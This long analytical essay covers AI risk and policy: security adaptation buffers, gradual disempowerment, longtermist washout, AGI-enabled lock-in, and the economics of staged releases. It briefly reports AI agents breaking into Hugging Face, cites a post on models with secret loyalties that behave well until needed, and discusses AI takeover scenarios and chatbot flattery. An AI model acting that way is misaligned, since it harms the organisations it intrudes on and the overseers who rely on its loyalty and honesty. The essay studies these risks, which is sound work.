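In 2025, Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET who used to sit on OpenAI's board, named the time society has to adapt the *adaptation buffer*. It starts when an ability first appears in a leading model and ends when that ability is widely available. The buffer exists because the first model with a new ability is usually very expensive to build, so only a few companies have one. Others catch up as costs fall. Toner thinks that keeping an ability scarce for good would take very intrusive controls, and that governments should use the buffer to prepare.

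Whether a buffer is long enough depends on who has to prepare. Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and attackers will have an equally good one after B months. An organisation starts work after s months and then fixes a share p of its remaining flaws each month. When the attackers get their model, the share of flaws still open is:

(1 − p)^(B − s)

| Flaws still open when attackers get the model | 4-month buffer | 8-month buffer | 12-month buffer |
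|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that starts at once and fixes half each month | 6% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| Hospital that starts after 3 months and fixes a tenth each month | 90% | 59% | 39% |
| The same hospital, starting at once | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| The same hospital, starting after 3 months but fixing a quarter each month | 75% | 24% | 8% |

A four-month buffer is plenty for the bank, but even a year leaves the hospital badly exposed. With four months, the hospital gains more by starting at once than by working two and a half times as fast, but with eight months the faster pace helps more. Some flaws will be more dangerous than others, so these percentages understate the safety of an organisation that fixes the worst ones first.

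### How long will the defender's window last?

Software security in autumn 2026 is a real test of a buffer. AI models can now find and exploit flaws that people have overlooked for years. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urged companies in *The Defender's Window* to use such models to repair their systems before attackers got equally good ones. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the window as the lead that the most advanced models have over open-weight models. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had begun to offer its strongest security abilities only to trusted defenders, but it can't limit access to an open-weight model that somebody else publishes.

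Brockman wrote that open-weight models with security abilities were "only a few months behind the frontier", and Kapoor and Narayanan also put the gap at a few months at most. Models can improve a lot in that time. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models scored 27 percent on a set of security challenges in August 2025 and 76 percent in November.

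For any particular ability, then, the window probably lasts a few months. But as long as the leading models keep improving, each new one gives defenders another head start, so "closing" may be the wrong word. The defenders' advantage would disappear if open-weight models caught up or somebody stole a leading model. The window also doesn't protect anyone from the companies that have the leading models. Hugging Face had no buffer when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July by combining previously unknown flaws with leaked login details.

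Defenders who do act can fix a lot. Brockman asked a publicly available model to check his personal website, a simple one with few obvious weak points. The model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. OpenAI put more than 250 people to work on its own systems and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Its agents wrote all the repairs, and the company had to reverse only 0.53 percent of them.

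The same exercise shows why smaller organisations will struggle. OpenAI found that 37 percent of the reported flaws were duplicates, and it reproduced only 19.5 percent on running software. It had to build special test environments to tell the real problems from the rest. It also found that some approved repairs hadn't yet reached all the machines that needed them. A volunteer who maintains a free software library can't assign 250 people to this work. Yet OpenAI estimates that open-source code underpins 70 to 90 percent of modern software, and small teams maintain many of the most important projects. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* names hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk in the coming months.

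OpenAI sells the security tools it urges people to use, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But Kapoor and Narayanan, who sell no such tools, also think that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies face real risks.

They are more hopeful about the long run. The early internet brought worms, programs that spread from computer to computer, and a 15-year-old knocked major shopping sites offline. Companies responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Developers later gained *fuzzers*, tools that feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no person can match. Anyone can download them, but they have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own code. Brockman hopes AI will help in a similar way, by writing more secure software and proving mathematically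 that the software is safe.

This history is good evidence that software makers adapt eventually, but weaker evidence about this autumn, because Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage for a time and that earlier government action might have reduced the damage. And if every new model reveals more flaws, the backlog levels off above zero, as the number of wrong credit marks did. With ten new flaws a month, it settles at 20 for the bank in the table and 100 for the slow hospital.

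The hospital may need outside help, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the obstacles to providing it. Resilience requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations to act. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on this underwhelming. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president can do much of it alone.

### Harms that use up the capacity to respond

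The argument so far assumes that society will be as capable of dealing with each new harm as it was with the last. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing about AI catastrophe instead describes a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system.

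She describes how this could happen using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one part, spreads to connected parts, and grows as each failure puts more strain on those that remain. Beyond some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. In her imagined world of 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

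In this account, ordinary correction fails because society recovers only partly from each disruption before the next one comes. Suppose a country's capacity to cope starts at 100 points, each disruption removes 10, and the country regains 2 a month. If disruptions come every five months, it recovers fully each time. If they come every four months, it regains only 8 points before the next. After a year, its capacity has fallen by only 6 points, which hardly anyone would notice. After ten years, it has fallen to 40, and a shock that removes 50 points would leave the country unable to cope.

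The example also shows what is uncertain about the hypothesis, because a small change in how often disruptions come, or how fast people recover, decides whether their effects accumulate. Kasirzadeh's evidence comes from other systems, including financial markets, electricity grids and the climate, where small disturbances can spread or build up. She offers the 2040 scenario as a thought experiment and leaves it to other work to find the thresholds. Disruptions can also make a society stronger, just as the early worms led to better software security. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern with gradual harm, but they think it is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence and worry less about attackers than about companies that put profit first.

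Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, is more specific about how one harm makes another worse. Suppose an agency's investigators can handle ten cases a week. Seven cyberattacks alone would leave nothing undone, and neither would six frauds, but together they leave three cases a week that nobody investigates. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes four ways in which AI could reduce a society's ability to respond:

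- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Dealing with some harms could use up the money, staff and attention that others need.
- Rich people could shield themselves from the damage and so see little reason to use their power to stop it.
- Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Historical evidence supports parts of this. Bales cites research that links inequality to political instability, and he notes that Covid left Britain's health services with little spare capacity at its peaks. He argues that enough harms of this kind could eventually give a few people or countries extreme power, or leave most important decisions to AI systems that nobody can control. His argument doesn't assume a superintelligent system or a sudden leap in technology.

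Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, so his paper is a poor guide to how likely this is. He acknowledges that harms can also offset one another. A dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and AI could make governments more capable. He also thinks disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far, so one of his four mechanisms has probably had little effect yet.

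### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any crisis. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and companies need them as workers and customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century.

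If AI does most of that work more cheaply, this second kind of influence fades, and Kulveit and colleagues think much of the first would fade as a result. Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by a tenth of all workers costs it 8 percent of its income for as long as the strike lasts. If wages supply only 10 percent of revenue, because most taxes now come from AI companies, the same strike costs it 1 percent. Police and soldiers can also check a government by refusing to fire on a crowd, and automated weapons would remove that check.

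Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the state will correct the economy, or that voters will correct the state. Power in one area can damage another as easily as correct it, as when tobacco companies used their money to influence both politicians and public opinion. A correction may also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a government that used to depend on them. Finally, the same competitive pressure applies everywhere, so a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't.

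Kulveit and colleagues' best real-world evidence is the *rentier state*, a country that lives on oil or similar income and needs little tax from its citizens. Such governments tend to be less answerable to their people. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues, which suggests that strong institutions can survive even when a government doesn't depend on its taxpayers. Pensioners are another counterexample, because politicians court them even though most no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both cases come from countries that still need workers, soldiers and officials.

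A more basic objection is that AI may never replace people so completely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. They think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be profitable, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect close supervision to be too slow to compete. Experience to date can't settle this, since no economy has yet been able to do without most of its workers. Kulveit and colleagues also write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process if it starts.

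### Will the institutions that correct harms survive them?

These accounts agree more than their conclusions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor list the decline of the free press, worsening working conditions and democratic backsliding among the serious risks of normal AI. Kasirzadeh, Bales, and Kulveit and colleagues all describe gradual change. The accounts disagree mainly about whether the institutions that correct harms, such as courts, the press, elections and workers' power to bargain, will keep working while the harms arrive.

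The hopeful cases all involve institutions that worked. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes and automated trading may have played a part, regulators added curbs on trading. The driverless car company Cruise fell behind its safer rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. If regulators had been too overloaded to investigate or too dependent on the industry to act, neither example would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

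This suggests that anyone who relies on adaptation has to sort AI harms by whether they damage the people or organisations that would adapt. A cyberattack that shuts a factory for a week doesn't make the courts or the press less able to do their jobs. Convincing fake recordings could do more lasting damage, even if each one fools few people, because judges and voters may stop believing genuine recordings too. That would make even harms unrelated to fakes harder to prove.

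The two sides expect different things to happen, so some observations would favour one over the other.

| Where to look | Favours adaptation in time | Favours gradual erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | People harmed by AI win cases while the product is still in use | AI-written claims swamp the courts, and delays grow every year |
| Press | Reporters keep exposing AI failures, and companies respond | Newsrooms close, and people dismiss true reports as fakes |
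| Elections | Politicians lose office over AI harms, and policy changes | Large majorities want a change in AI policy for years and get none |
| Work | Labour keeps its share of income, and strikes still win concessions | Labour's share falls for years while the economy grows |
| Software | Repairs get faster with each new model | The backlog of known flaws grows with each new model |

Economic growth isn't in the table because both sides can explain it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of disempowerment in which people get richer while their share of economic power shrinks. They suggest tracking labour's share of income, AI's share of the economy, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Labour's share is already measured and has been steady for so long that a sustained fall would be informative, although other causes, such as foreign competition, could also lower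 it.

The time people need to recover from each disruption is probably a better guide to whether Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is right than a few calm years, because the hypothesis allows for calm until the trigger comes. Ecologists have found that lakes and some other natural systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If hospitals took two weeks to reopen after a cyberattack this year, three weeks next year and five the year after, that would be a bad sign even if attacks were becoming rarer.

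## Asking whether the effect lasts into the distant future

A family that wrongly loses a mortgage may lose its home, but nobody can say whether the mistake will make the world better or worse in the year 3026. Many people think the effects of most present acts *wash out*, meaning that the expected difference between doing one thing and doing another shrinks towards zero over time. If so, most residual harms hardly matter for the long-term future, though they matter just as much to the people harmed.

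*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our acts today, but accepts that washing out happens in some decisions. It points out that washing out concerns predictions, and that the actual effects of an act may never vanish. If a chatbot's mistake keeps a woman at work for ten extra minutes, she may later conceive a different child, who will have different descendants. But nobody can tell whether those descendants will do more good than the others would have, so the mistake does not change the expected value of the distant future.

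Schwitzgebel goes furthest in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, arguing that we can't justifiably believe that anything we do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years ahead. He says we can't even justifiably believe that a nuclear war would be more likely to have bad consequences than good ones on that scale. This is hard to accept, but it is compatible with many predictable effects over decades or centuries.

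### How quickly events erase a difference

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, turns the dispute into a calculation. Suppose that events that erase a difference arrive at random, at an average rate of r per year. The chance that the difference survives for t years is then:

e^(−rt)

With r = 0.001, half of such differences are gone after about 693 years. The chance that a difference survives is 90 percent after a century, 37 percent after 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. For most of the harms in earlier sections, r is much higher. If lenders replace a faulty method of scoring applicants every five years on average, r is 0.2, and the chance that its effects last more than a century is about 1 in 500 million.

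A difference disappears when somebody undoes the harm or when the same harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer releases a model that helps swindlers, and a rival would have released a similar one two years later. The swindling may go on for decades, but after two years the first developer's decision no longer makes a difference. Every developer can say this, like Parfit's torturers. A regulator who can restrain all of them at once should therefore use a lower r than any one of them would.

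Tarsney applies the model to two grants of $1 million. One pays for public health programmes in poor countries and produces about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other reduces the risk of human extinction. For the second grant, he deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that if everyone alive worked only on reducing this risk for a thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving that long would rise by just one percentage point. The grant buys 20,000 hours of that work, which raises the chance by about 1 in 50 trillion. He counts only benefits that arrive more than a thousand years from now.

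The result depends on r and on how many people there will be. If the population stays constant, adding up e^(−rt) over all future years gives 1/r, so a tenfold fall in r makes the total ten times larger. If people spread into space at a steady speed in every direction, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. Adding up t³ × e^(−rt) then gives 6/r⁴, so a tenfold fall in r makes the total 10,000 times larger, because the difference lasts ten times as long and the later years have far more people in them.

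| r per year | Half-life | Value of the extinction grant if people stay on Earth (public health grant = 1) | Value if they spread into space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 693 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 6,900 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 69,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 690,000 years | 0.012 | 47 million |

The last column doesn't follow the fourth power exactly, because Tarsney also counts people on Earth, who matter most when r is high, and because stars are much sparser outside our galaxy. The extinction grant is better if people settle space and r is below about 0.000135. If they stay on Earth, r has to be below about 1 in 83 million, though a less pessimistic view of what the grant achieves would raise that limit a great deal.

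Nobody knows r, and uncertainty about it gives long-term effects more weight. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that r is 0.01 and a 1 percent chance that it is 0.000001. A difference then lasts about 10,100 years on average, and 99 percent of that average comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney finds that a one-in-a-million chance of both space settlement and an r as low as 0.000001 is enough to make the extinction grant 47 times as valuable as the other grant. He is rightly uneasy about this, because the same reasoning could make almost any harm look enormous if there is a tiny chance that it never ends.

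It seems sensible to ask what mechanism would make a harm last before assigning it a very low r. Extinction has an obvious one. Tarsney suspects that changes to institutions and values are easier to undo, or more likely to happen later anyway, so their r may be much higher.

### States that the world tends not to leave

Greaves and MacAskill answer the washing-out view by arguing that some states of the world are *persistent*, meaning that once the world is in one, it can be expected to stay there for an extremely long time. Suppose the world could soon settle into either of two such states, one much better than the other. An act that changes the odds between them has an expected effect that lasts as long as the states do.

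Extinction is their clearest example, since a species that has died out is very unlikely to evolve again. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill is less sure that nothing would replace humanity. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth, and puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space at around 50 percent. If these civilisations were as good as ours, they would partly make up for the loss, and preventing human extinction might be worth about 75 percent less than it seems.

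The other main example is AI. Greaves and MacAskill describe a superintelligent system that takes power for itself, and a dictator who uses one to crush all opposition and then hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. Even if the future holds only 100 trillion people, by far the lowest of their three estimates, each $100 spent this way does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with about 0.025 lives saved by spending $100 on malaria bednets.

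They concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports the guesses about AI. The estimate of 100 lives also assumes that the difference lasts for the whole million years over which those people would live. If r is 0.001, the difference would last 1,000 years on average and the estimate would fall to about 0.1 lives, which still beats bednets. If r is 0.01, it would last 100 years on average and the estimate would fall to about 0.01 lives, which doesn't. The argument therefore doesn't need the difference to last a million years, but it does need it to last for centuries.

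Most residual harms don't come close to having effects that last into the distant future. Bad advice about painkillers, for example, can kill people without moving the world towards any particular permanent state. This fits Thorstad's view in *The scope of longtermism* that long-run effects dominate some decisions, but far fewer than longtermists claim.

### How AI could cause lock-in

Hitler promised a Thousand-Year Reich, but it lasted twelve years. Rulers have generally failed to make their arrangements permanent because foreigners invaded, supporters rebelled, successors disagreed or new technology changed what people wanted. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these obstacles.

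A permanent regime first needs an accurate record of the values it is trying to preserve. A written constitution leaves later judges to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new problem. An AI system could store a much fuller account of their values and answer questions about it, and computers can copy that system almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted before the next check. With three independent copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong digit is about 1 in 3,400. With eleven copies, it is less than 1 in 2 billion. Averaging, which does little for most victims of AI errors, would work extremely well for a regime trying to keep its values unchanged.

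The regime also has to act on those values. If loyal AI systems replaced its soldiers and officials, nobody would be left to carry out a coup. MacAskill imagines an AGI that enforces a constitution across the world. Its aims might slowly change as it learned, so the regime would keep the original version and restart it from time to time to check whether the current one had kept its aims.

Succession would also be less of a problem, because a ruler might live indefinitely or leave power to an AI copy of himself. MacAskill adds that most future beings will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences. If citizens were designed to approve of a dictator, he wouldn't need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, each generation could build its own moral blind spots into the next. People might also alter their own minds so that they could never give up a religion or a political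 party.

Shocks from outside might become rarer as well. Better forecasting would help a regime avoid blunders, and new inventions would stop disrupting it once people had discovered nearly everything. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Several powers could reach a permanent balance if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen between star systems, in which case whoever settled them first might keep them for good.

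A regime wouldn't need all of this on its first day. MacAskill describes *lock-in escape velocity*, in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. If they have a 90 percent chance of getting through each stage, their chance of still being in power after ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 35 percent. If they also halve the risk of failure at each stage, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, their chance of lasting forever is about 81 percent. Tarsney's model assumes that r stays constant, but these leaders keep lowering it.

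The process could begin with a fault that safeguards missed. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists secret loyalties among the ways AI could help somebody stage a coup. A model that secretly aimed to help one person might behave well until that person needed it, so the post recommends audits for such loyalties.

Finnveden and colleagues mostly claim that lock-in is possible, not that anyone will choose it. They think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, and they are more confident about storing values than about getting AI systems to follow them. MacAskill goes further and expects this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. He bases that figure on judgment, not a model.

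### Would rivalry, drift or discovery undo it?

History gives some reasons to doubt that an effect will last. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because something else usually removes dictators first. MacAskill answers that a long period of upheaval doesn't prove that upheaval will continue, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably before it settles in one slot.

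*Drift* is a more technical objection. An AI system that governs a changing world has to keep learning, and what it learns may gradually alter its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having many copies with slightly different experiences vote on each decision, which would cancel random drift but not drift that a new fact causes in every copy. Restarting the original version only partly solves this, because somebody has to tell it what has happened since, and how they tell it may affect its answer. Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing several copies in different ways and letting them argue. I don't see how anyone could be sure that this works for a million years, and they don't claim to be sure either.

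New inventions or moral arguments could also unsettle a regime. The regime could respond by banning research, and even philosophy. But a ban would be safe only if the regime had no serious rivals, because it would fall behind any that kept inventing. It might also never develop the means to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

That makes rivalry the most important objection. Assadi (2025), in *Will humanity choose its future?*, argues that competition can push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, as it did when farming spread. He names three conditions that could in principle prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders. MacAskill's routes to lock-in rely on much the same conditions. If none of them holds, competition may well break up any attempt at lock-in, but it won't necessarily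 correct the harm, because a cruel regime could lose to one that is equally cruel and better at making weapons.

### Keeping the means of correction

Some thinkers trust the process of finding and fixing mistakes, without trying to predict which mistakes will matter. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper complained that political theorists since Plato had asked who should rule. Because any answer may turn out badly, he thought they should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. His test of a democracy was whether people can remove their government without bloodshed. A country can pass this test even if its voters choose badly, as long as they can later reverse their choice.

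Popper's remedy needs elections that the government can lose, soldiers and officials who will obey the result, and voters who can find out what the government has done. He knew that a majority might elect a tyrant, so holding elections doesn't guarantee that they will continue. A government with automated police could keep holding elections and ignore any it lost. Gradual disempowerment would weaken the same check without anyone planning it.

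In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch extends Popper's approach to all knowledge. He holds that problems are inevitable but people can solve them with the right knowledge, which grows when people propose and criticise explanations. Societies that suppress criticism to stay safe lose the ability to deal with dangers they didn't foresee. This is probably the best philosophical case for releasing imperfect technology, since testing will never reveal every fault and a society that stops experimenting stops learning how to fix them.

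However, Deutsch gives no deadline for solving problems, and a soluble problem can still kill people before anyone solves it. Criticism also needs critics who are free to speak and who don't all check their ideas with the same few models.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should first reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe to a low level, then begin a *long reflection* to work out what is really valuable before doing anything irreversible. He suggests that this should last centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute, quoted in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years.

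The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a terrible plan (*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, 2021). One serious difficulty is enforcement. The reflection fails if any group can start settling the galaxy while everyone else is still thinking, so somebody must be able to stop such a group anywhere, for centuries. Whoever holds that power could also decide that the reflection should never end, or that it has already reached the conclusion they like. People might also reason worse if they could no longer try things out.

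Finnveden and colleagues suggest a way to reduce this tension. An institution could resist all changes except those made in ways that people endorse in advance, such as by democratic vote or because people changed their minds after moral reflection. Human rights might be safer under such an institution than in a world where any future government could abolish them. But someone would have to define what counts as a proper vote, including whether AI systems can vote, and a mistake in that definition would be very hard to correct.

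Popper, Deutsch and Ord can all tolerate a great many bad policies, but their remedies all fail if the people who would object to those policies are gone or can no longer act on their objections.

### Harm to welfare and harm to the capacity to correct

A harm to *welfare* makes people's lives worse, while a harm to the *capacity to correct* makes them less able to discover harms, argue about them or fix them. Many events cause both kinds of harm, but the two can look very different at first.

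Suppose a country has 50 unresolved wrongful decisions by AI systems. Each month, 10 new ones arrive and courts, journalists and complaints offices resolve 20 percent of the backlog, so the number stays at 50. Now compare two accidents. In the first, a faulty update causes 100 extra wrongful decisions at once. In the second, the country closes most of its complaints offices, and the share resolved each month falls to 2 percent.

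| Unresolved wrongful decisions | Faulty update | Closed complaints offices |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 150 | 50 |
| After 1 month | 130 | 59 |
| After 1 year | 57 | 147 |
| After 5 years | 50 | 366 |

The update would make the news, but its effects almost disappear within a year, and only because the complaints offices are still open. The closures might not make the news, but they make every later mistake last longer. Much of the fading that looks natural happens because people correct mistakes, so an AI system that makes those people less effective lowers r for many harms at once.

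Damage to the capacity to correct isn't always permanent. The country could reopen its complaints offices after an election or a newspaper campaign. West Germany became a stable democracy after 1945, although foreign armies first had to defeat the regime that had destroyed Germany's previous democracy. The damage becomes lock-in when it also leaves nobody able to repair it, including outsiders. Anthropic's statement about irrecoverable mistakes fits this case better than it fits a large but temporary loss.

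Surveillance software that identifies protest organisers before they can meet may injure nobody when a government installs it, but it weakens the people most likely to get it removed.

Chatbot flattery is harder to classify. If it leads a user to lose a friend, it harms that user's welfare, and the harm will probably fade within a lifetime. If it made hundreds of millions of people less willing to consider that they might be wrong, it would also damage the criticism that Popper and Deutsch rely on. In experiments, Cheng and colleagues found a shift of that kind immediately after people read a flattering reply. Nobody has yet shown that the shift lasts, or that it spreads from private quarrels to politics.

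## Deciding whether to release now, release in stages or wait

Few AI faults will still matter in a thousand years, but a developer that suspects one has to decide now whether to release the product to everyone, start with a few users, or hold it back and keep testing. The best choice depends mostly on whether the developer can undo the release and whether it can find the fault before releasing the product.

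### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government could turn a forest into farmland. It knows roughly what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has checked its plants for useful medicines. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever, using the average of the forest's possible values. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses a similar case to show that this comparison leaves out a third option, which is to wait, find out what the forest contains, and clear it only if it turns out to be worth little. If the government clears the forest first, it can no longer act on that information.

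*Option value* is the extra value that waiting has because it lets people act on what they learn later. The idea comes from two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible act too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

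This argument doesn't always favor caution. The 1974 paper itself warned that an irreversible act may still be worth doing, in a passage quoted by Fisher and Hanemann (1985) in *Quasi-Option Value*. Irreversibility is one drawback to weigh among others, and waiting has no option value if nobody will learn anything in the meantime. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, option value justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. The original proofs cover all-or-nothing choices and linear benefits. Economists have since found exceptions in more complicated cases, though Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the real exceptions are unusual.

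### An example with two periods

A product brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that it has a fault, which would cause harm of 40 in each period of use. If the developer releases the product to everyone now, the developer will know by the end of the first period whether it has the fault.

Suppose first that the harm stops when the developer withdraws the product. Releasing now is then worth 10:

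1. In the first period, the product brings 10 and has a 20 percent chance of doing 40 of harm, so it is worth 10 − 8 = 2.
2. In the second period, there is an 80 percent chance that the product is sound and brings another 10. If it is faulty, the developer withdraws it and gets nothing. The average is 8.

If tests can find the fault, a developer that waits gets nothing in the first period and 8 in the second. Waiting therefore loses the 2 from the first period for no gain.

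Now suppose customers have rebuilt their businesses around the product and can't stop using it. In the second period, a faulty product still brings a benefit of 10 but also does 40 of harm, for a net loss of 30. The second period is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so releasing now is worth only 4, while waiting is still worth 8.

A developer that waited without testing would release the product blind in the second period, which is worth 10 − 8 = 2. Testing raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8. The difference of 6, the option value, equals a 20 percent chance of avoiding a loss of 30. A developer that ignored the option value would compare 4 for releasing now with 2 for waiting, and would release the product at once.

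But if only real use reveals the fault, the developer learns nothing by waiting. Waiting is then worth just 2, and releasing now is better even though nobody can undo the release.

A small first release may avoid this dilemma. Suppose the developer starts with 5 percent of users, which is enough to reveal the fault, and those users can't stop using the product:

1. The first period is worth 5 percent of 2, or 0.1.
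2. If the product is sound, everyone gets it in the second period. An 80 percent chance of 10 is worth 8.
3. If it is faulty, the first users are stuck with 5 percent of the loss of 30, or 1.5. A 20 percent chance of that costs 0.3.

The total is 0.1 + 8 − 0.3 = 7.8, almost as much as waiting for a perfect test.

| | Release now | Wait | Start with 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stops on withdrawal, tests can find the fault | 10 | 8 | 8.1 |
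| Harm stops on withdrawal, only use reveals the fault | 10 | 2 | 8.1 |
| Harm continues, tests can find the fault | 4 | 8 | 7.8 |
| Harm continues, only use reveals the fault | 4 | 2 | 7.8 |

The last column assumes that the small release is certain to reveal any fault. If it reveals nothing, the developer releases in the second period without knowing whether there is a fault, and when the harm can't be stopped, the staged release is worth 2.1 instead of 7.8. A staged release breaks even with releasing now if the small release has a one-in-three chance of revealing the fault. A developer that proposes a staged release should therefore be able to explain why the first stage would reveal the fault.

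### Why two economic models disagree about speed

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the case for going slowly. In its model, many industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In its numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster, such as widespread misuse. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the industries using the technology by then can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power.

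People can learn about the technology's risk without using it. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated risk, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. An industry should switch to the technology once its gain for the year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, multiplied by the chance that the industry can't switch back and by the lasting cost of being stuck. With Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, this rule gives the following dates.

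| Yearly growth of the new technology (old technology: 2 percent) | Least dangerous industry switches | Most dangerous industry switches |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 percent | After about 18 years | After about 43 years |
| 3.8 percent | After about 9 years | After about 59 years |

Faster progress is a reason to release AI earlier in the safest industries but later in the most dangerous ones. The dangerous industries should wait longer because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful, and a few years' delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

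These waits are long partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies begin equally good, so the first industries to switch gain nothing at the start. Under the same rule, if the new technology began 20 percent better and grew at 2.6 percent, the safest industry would switch after about 3 years and the most dangerous after about 35. AI already helps in many jobs, so the 18-year wait shouldn't be taken literally. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress how uncertain their parameters are.

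Their result about companies is more robust. A company that bears only part of the damage switches to the technology too early, and the wrong industries may switch first. For example, a social media platform might profit from disinformation that could be disastrous for democracy. A single tax on every industry can delay the switch but can't change the order in which industries make it. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a *regulatory sandbox*, in which industries with little potential for harm can use the technology freely and the others have to wait.

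Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption and often gets the opposite answer. In his model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of people who use it. If they can stop using it later, learning is a reason to adopt it faster. This holds even for a pessimist. If the harm in the example above is 60 instead of 40, the expected harm of 12 exceeds the benefit of 10, so without learning nobody should release the product. But a reversible release has an expected loss of 2 in the first period and an expected gain of 8 in the second, so it is worth 6.

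If adoption is irreversible, the two models' conclusions are closer. Gans finds that the chance to learn more should make an optimist slow down and may make a pessimist try the technology on a limited scale. In the original example, with a harm of 40 that nobody can stop, it is best under his assumption to start with two-thirds of users, which is worth about 4.7. Starting with 5 percent is worth 2.4, less than releasing to everyone, because it has only a 5 percent chance of revealing the fault.

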